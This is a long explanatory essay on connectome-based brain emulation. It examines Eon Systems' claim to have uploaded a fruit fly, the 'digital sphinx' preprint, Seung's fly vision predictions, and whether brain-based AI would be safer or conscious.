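In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats. On 8 March its chief executive, Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the "uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy". The 91% figure comes from Shiu's 2024 paper and is based on 164 predictions, none of which involved a virtual body. In another announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which matches the model's score on the screen.

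Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system works. It repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's model calculates how the brain responds.
3. A program reads a few output neurons that Eon's team chose by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two control turning, one controls forward speed and others start grooming, while MN9 signals feeding.
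4. Controllers in a virtual body called NeuroMechFly turn these signals into movement, which changes what the fly senses.

The controllers produce most of the visible movement. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to send commands to go forward or turn. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord convert such commands into leg movements. Eon also uses only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.

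The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few lines of code (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. NeuroMechFly's creators had already published similar footage made without a connectome. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment, and that the controllers can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step.

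These objections don't show that the brain model is useless. Shiu's earlier experiments are decent evidence that the model sends sugar and dust signals to the right neurons. The video adds very little, because it would look much the same if the model were wrong.

Eon Systems concedes much of this in its technical post. It calls the visual activity in the video "decorative" because that activity hardly affects what the fly does. It also says the links between brain and body are somewhat arbitrary, and that the results don't prove structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Shiu said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

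Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that by this standard, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and so would any brain model that uses anatomical data. It's reasonable to grade emulations by quality, but a person who paid to be uploaded would expect more than a controller that makes a body walk in a generic human way.

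### A worm that walks like a fly

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They had connected the wiring of the legless worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly body. One artificial network fed the body's sensations into the worm's neurons, and another turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The group kept the worm's wiring fixed and trained the artificial networks with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, until the body walked like a fly.

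It walked well. All of the learning happened in the artificial networks, and Brunton's group suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. Reviewers at the journal eLife liked the demonstration but complained that the group hadn't tested that claim. One also pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the trained networks may have used a real rhythm from the worm. Even if they did, realistic walking is not evidence that the brain in the middle is a fly's.

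The sphinx is not exactly like Eon's fly, since Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand. But they share a weakness, which is that their ability to walk comes from a trained component outside the connectome.

Another eLife reviewer asked how Brunton's group would have known their model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it. Running the same system with random or shuffled wiring, to see whether the behaviour gets worse, is part of the answer. Shiu and colleagues did this for MN9 in 2024. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, a co-author of the visual system model, told The Transmitter that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its fly was more accurate than a random network.

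After the male fly map came out in September 2026, hobbyists posted videos of virtual fly brains playing Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects with available code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber player had overlearned a single track.

### What the maps leave out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or how much input the receiving neuron needs to fire. These depend on each cell's biophysics, including its ion channels. Both 2024 models also leave out gap junctions (electrical synapses) and neuromodulators, the subject of Marder's objection.

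Some of the wrong predictions made by Shiu and colleagues' model show the effects of such gaps. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and it probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses feeding. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also wrongly predicts that a neuron called Usnea isn't needed for feeding. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides (small proteins that can act as neuromodulators), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

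A wiring map also lacks the rules for learning. It records some of the results of past learning, but not how new experiences would change the wiring. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. A person uploaded with the same limitation might keep their old memories but could not form new long-term ones.

The usual argument for taking these gaps seriously is the worm, whose map is 40 years old and has only about 7,000 connections. In 2015 a neuroscientist who studies the worm argued that if any brain could be simulated even roughly, it should be this one (quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*). Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that failing so far doesn't make something impossible.

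He is right about the logic, but 11 years later a reviewer of the sphinx paper still called the modelling of the worm's behaviour "largely unsatisfying". There are several likely reasons. The worm map that Brunton's group used doesn't mark which connections excite and which inhibit. Experiments on living worms have also found that anatomy alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads. Shiu and colleagues take this as a sign that signals outside the synapses matter. Finally, Seung conceded that worm neurons are too varied for the shared models his slogan relies on.

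Some of these problems are avoided in the fly, since software can predict whether its connections are excitatory or inhibitory and many of its neurons come in large groups of the same type. The fly is also an easier case than a human because, as Mineault notes, wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines function, while function in the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. A model that works using wiring common to all flies is therefore weak evidence that anyone could recover what one person has learned.

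### What a real fly emulation would have to do

According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a copy of a fly should be able to do everything the original could, rather than just match a few of its behaviours, even in situations nobody had planned for. Its inner workings should also be realistic enough for the results of experiments on it to hold for living flies.

The Carboncopies Foundation would judge an emulation mainly by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during a task and outside one. A good place to start is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Researchers could compare the emulation's compass with recordings they hadn't used to build it, and check that the emulation can learn and that it responds differently to sugar when hungry and when full. At each stage they would need to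 show that the real connectome does better than a shuffled one.

A model could pass all of these tests and still simulate only a generic fly. An upload would also have to carry the memories of one individual. Researchers could test this by training a fly to avoid a particular smell, mapping its brain, and checking whether the copy avoids the smell while a copy of an untrained fly does not. If the trained fly's copy failed, it would be hard to tell whether the map had missed the memory or the simulation had failed to use it. If it passed, the copy would have something that only that fly had learned, but Szalavitz's question about whether such a copy is the original would remain open.

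## Why build digital brains, and what would they mean for AI?

Seung has moved from mapping brains to building them. Vance (2025) announced Seung's start-up, Memazing, on 17 December 2025 in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. Core Memory's podcast interview with Seung, *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), came out the same day. According to its introduction, the company wants to work out from brain maps how animal brains operate and use that knowledge to create a new kind of computer intelligence.

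In the introduction, the host lists three possible benefits: AI that uses less energy because its design follows real brains, help in aligning AI with human intelligence, and a major step towards emulating human brains and perhaps uploading minds. The host doesn't attribute any of these to Seung. There seems to have been no further news of the company by early December 2026.

Investors have already funded another company on the strength of the energy argument. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish, which studies real neurons in order to copy them, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The company promises AI that runs on as much power as a laptop uses, instead of a server rack.

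Simulating a brain on ordinary computers can have the opposite effect. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) cite detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons that take about 500 hours of a processor core's time to simulate one second. Running such a model in real time would take about 1.8 million cores, even though it has fewer than half as many neurons as a fly. Simple neurons like those in Shiu's fly model take far less computing power. Even so, large savings would probably require finding out what makes brains efficient and building that into new software or chips.

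### What changed after 2012?

In 2012 Seung thought simulation was harder than its enthusiasts believed. He was still cautious in October 2024, when he wrote in his paper on fly vision that network models of neural activity might not improve his predictions yet because they had too many unknown parameters. Fourteen months later he had a company to build digital brains.

One possible reason for the shift, though this is an inference, is the success of the fly models, particularly the one that learned its missing parameters through training. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) suggest going further by training an AI model on data from a piece of tissue for which researchers have both the wiring and some recordings of activity. The model would learn to estimate synapse strengths and neuron excitability. If that worked, it would remove much of the obstacle Seung named in 2024.

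His laboratory had also stopped image analysis, which left him freer to work on what the maps mean, and funding and interest were growing. Since then, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) has described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though it reports doubts about whether the model would be feasible or useful.

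The shift may be smaller than it looks. Seung's sharpest remarks in 2012 were about simulating people, and Memazing is starting with animals.

### Reading a fly's eye

In 2012 Seung called taking a brain apart the inverse of building an artificial one. Each job has helped with the other. In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel drew hypothetical wiring diagrams for the visual cortex. These diagrams inspired convolutional networks, according to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, a companion paper on the fly. Seung's lab used convolutional networks to trace the fly's neurons, and now interprets the fly's visual system as if it were such a network.

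This has led to two findings. One is that many types of inhibitory neuron perform normalisation, a common step in image processing. They pool the activity in a neighbourhood and use it to inhibit the neurons there. The other is the shape-vision circuit in Seung's 2024 paper.

The optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain behind each eye, has more than 200 cell types of its own. Physiologists had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of them, and had never reported any from Dm3, a family of three types whose input branches point in three directions. Seung set out to predict what Dm3 cells respond to before anyone had measured it. He considers this a more stringent test than using a connectome to explain a function already known, as researchers had done successfully with motion and heading.

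He started from a cell type that physiologists already understood. A fly sees the world as a grid of hexagons, and each hexagon has its own Tm1 cell, which responds when that spot gets darker. Tm1 provides Dm3's strongest input by a large margin. For every Dm3 cell, Seung plotted where on the grid its Tm1 inputs came from and how many synapses each one made, then averaged the plots for each type:

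f(r) = average number of synapses a Dm3 cell receives from the Tm1 cell at displacement r

The plots for single cells are typically streaks about four times as long as they are wide, and the three types line up with the three axes of the grid. If a Dm3 cell simply adds up its Tm1 inputs, then for a cell at position x:

response(x) = sum over r of f(r) × (Tm1 activity at x + r)

A convolutional network does the same calculation when it slides a small filter across an image. Suppose the filter has nine synapses from each of three hexagons in a row. A dark bar along the row activates all three Tm1 cells, for a total of 27, while a bar crossing the row activates only one, for a total of 9. So the cell should respond best to bars at one angle.

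Seung makes the same prediction for three partner types, called TmY. Each Dm3 type mainly inhibits the TmY type whose preferred angle is roughly perpendicular to its own, which could sharpen that TmY cell's preference. TmY cells mostly excite others of their own type, which could help the fly fill in a broken outline.

Further into the brain, the wiring becomes ambiguous. A cell type called LC10e receives input from two TmY types that respond best to different angles. If LC10e needs a lot of input to fire, it might detect corners, where both angles occur together, but if it needs only a little, either angle alone would make it fire. The map doesn't show how much input LC10e needs, so Seung offers the corner detector as speculation.

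Experimenters could test the main predictions by recording from Dm3 and TmY cells while a fly looks at bars of different angles and positions. If the area that drives each cell has the predicted size and shape, they could then look for subtler effects from bars just outside it. If the area is longer than predicted, indirect connections are also driving the cell, and some of the further predictions fail. One downstream type, LC15, receives input from all three TmY types, and in earlier recordings it responded to bars at any angle, as expected from its wiring. But Seung knew that result when he wrote the paper, so a new recording from Dm3 would be much better evidence.

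This method also suits the optic lobe unusually well, because the same cell types recur all over the visual field, so averaging them reveals a filter. In the central brain, most types consist of one neuron and its mirror image on the other side, so there is no repeated filter to find. A digital brain needs the central brain too, where the analogy with convolutional networks helps much less.

It is also unclear what AI would gain. The wiring patterns Seung found resemble ones that theorists proposed for the visual cortex more than 40 years ago, and the basic idea of a convolutional network predates the fly map by decades. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes the two fields as having diverged. Today's strongest AI systems were built without connectomes. Mineault and colleagues found that scores for how closely vision models match brain recordings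 had hardly changed in six years, while AI improved rapidly on many other benchmarks. This shows that AI can advance a long way without becoming more brain-like, though studying brains could still help improve it.

### Would a brain-based mind be safer?

Aligning an AI means making its goals and behaviour fit what people value and intend. Mineault and colleagues set out the case for using the brain as a guide. Humans are the only known beings with general intelligence, and they can cope with unfamiliar situations, interpret ambiguous instructions and cooperate, as people want AI to do. These abilities depend on the brain's structure and the way it learns, so a faithful model of a human brain should have them too. People could apply their existing moral rules to such a mind, and any failures might be of familiar kinds.

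Another version of the argument starts from the idea that perhaps only a small proportion of the possible systems that behave intelligently are safe for humans. An AI that only has to produce the right behaviour could be any of these systems. If it must also match a brain's wiring and activity, far fewer candidates remain, and the hope is that most of those are safe. Mineault and colleagues say this premise still needs careful examination.

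In vision, for example, an attacker can make an image-recognition network label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* argues that finding out how brains resist such tricks, and building that into AI, would solve an important safety problem. However, the network in the chihuahua example is convolutional, so the part of an animal's wiring that resembles a convolutional network is probably not what protects its vision. A digital brain would also have to reproduce the ways an animal's brain differs from such a network.

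Mineault and colleagues accept the obvious objection that people are not especially safe. People wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, and a copied brain would have its owner's motives. Even choosing an exemplary person to copy, such as Gandhi, would raise hard questions about values and identity, and the copy might differ from the original if the model contained a physical error or the copy had different experiences.

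They recommend copying selected properties of the brain instead. This is sensible, but it loses much of the appeal of a faithful copy, which could be made without knowing which features of a brain make its owner trustworthy. Selecting properties requires that knowledge, and the essay in The Transmitter acknowledges that many of the relevant features are poorly understood.

Even an emulation of a decent person might not stay safe. People have one body and one life, and they live among others of roughly equal power, which restrains them. Whoever controlled an emulation could run thousands of copies, speed them up, or remove scruples that got in the way.

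According to Mineault and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes would copy much less of the brain. Byrnes estimates that 96% of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during an animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that steer this learning. In an adult, the learned part is too complicated to understand directly, so Byrnes proposes working out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing them, and installing them in AI.

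Animal connectomes could help with this, because researchers have already begun to trace separate drives through the wiring of flies and mice. Maps could also show which parts of the cortex send input to the dopamine neurons, which signal whether a reward was better or worse than the animal expected. Researchers might use the size of that difference, together with the animal's expectation, to work out what its brain treats as rewarding. But the drives behind affection and parental care are among the least understood, and a mouse's social instincts are very different from human morality.

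The order of discovery matters too. If researchers found out how the cortex learns before they understood the drives that steer it, developers would have a more powerful learning method but no better idea of what goals to give an AI. The first of Memazing's three benefits, cheaper AI, would increase what AI can do even without the second. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that brain-inspired AI has historically aimed at greater capability, and they prefer projects that improve safety without adding much capability.

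A digital brain could also work without anyone understanding it. Jain and Lichtman propose that understanding a circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity, predict what happens when some neurons are silenced, and generate realistic artificial wiring. They doubt that looking for simple explanations will get far, because evolution fills brains with odd fixes. Their standard may be a good one for neuroscience, but it is too weak for safety, because a model could meet it while nobody knew why the simulated animal did what it did.

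Finally, a human connectome may come too late to help. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from similar figures to $20–59 trillion for a human brain, although they think newer light-microscope methods might bring this below $1 billion within ten years. Unless those methods succeed, AI systems far more capable than today's will probably exist well before anyone has a human connectome.

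Whatever he told the podcast about alignment, Seung does not appear to have published any view on AI risk or regulation.

### Would a simulated brain be conscious?

A digital brain would be easy to control because people could copy, edit and delete it, but doing so could wrong the brain if it were conscious. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* describes transferring consciousness to machines as a subject that has moved from science fiction into serious academic debate.

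Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so the material doesn't matter as long as the causal pattern is the same. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and they still say that they see colours and feel pain. If consciousness has gone by the end, either it vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the person with a brain of chips would be conscious too.

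The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the starting assumption. Neurons are living cells whose signalling is bound up with their metabolism, so a chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be alive. Seth thinks consciousness is rooted in the way a living body regulates itself to stay alive, and points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculator actually adds. They disagree about whether simulating a brain would produce consciousness or only model it, and a better connectome would not settle that.

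Karl Friston, another neuroscientist, takes a position between these two. In a 2021 paper with the philosopher Wanja Wiese, he accepts that consciousness might have a computational explanation, but distinguishes a system that is conscious from one that simulates a conscious being. For him, it matters whether the machine's own physical processes carry out the relevant computation or only represent something else that does. So the same wiring diagram might produce a conscious mind on one kind of hardware but not on another.

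Functionalists don't have to think that current models are conscious. In their view, a conscious model would have to copy the right causal pattern, and nobody knows how much detail that includes. Anything the fly models leave out might matter.

Seung has shown interest in the question but, as far as his published remarks go, has not answered it. In December 2025 he spoke first at a gathering near Stanford on "synthesizing consciousness through neuroscience", whose guests included AI researchers, philosophers and a former monk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. His connectome hypothesis leaves the question open, because someone could believe that a person's wiring holds everything distinctive about them and still agree with Seth that running it on a computer would produce no experience.
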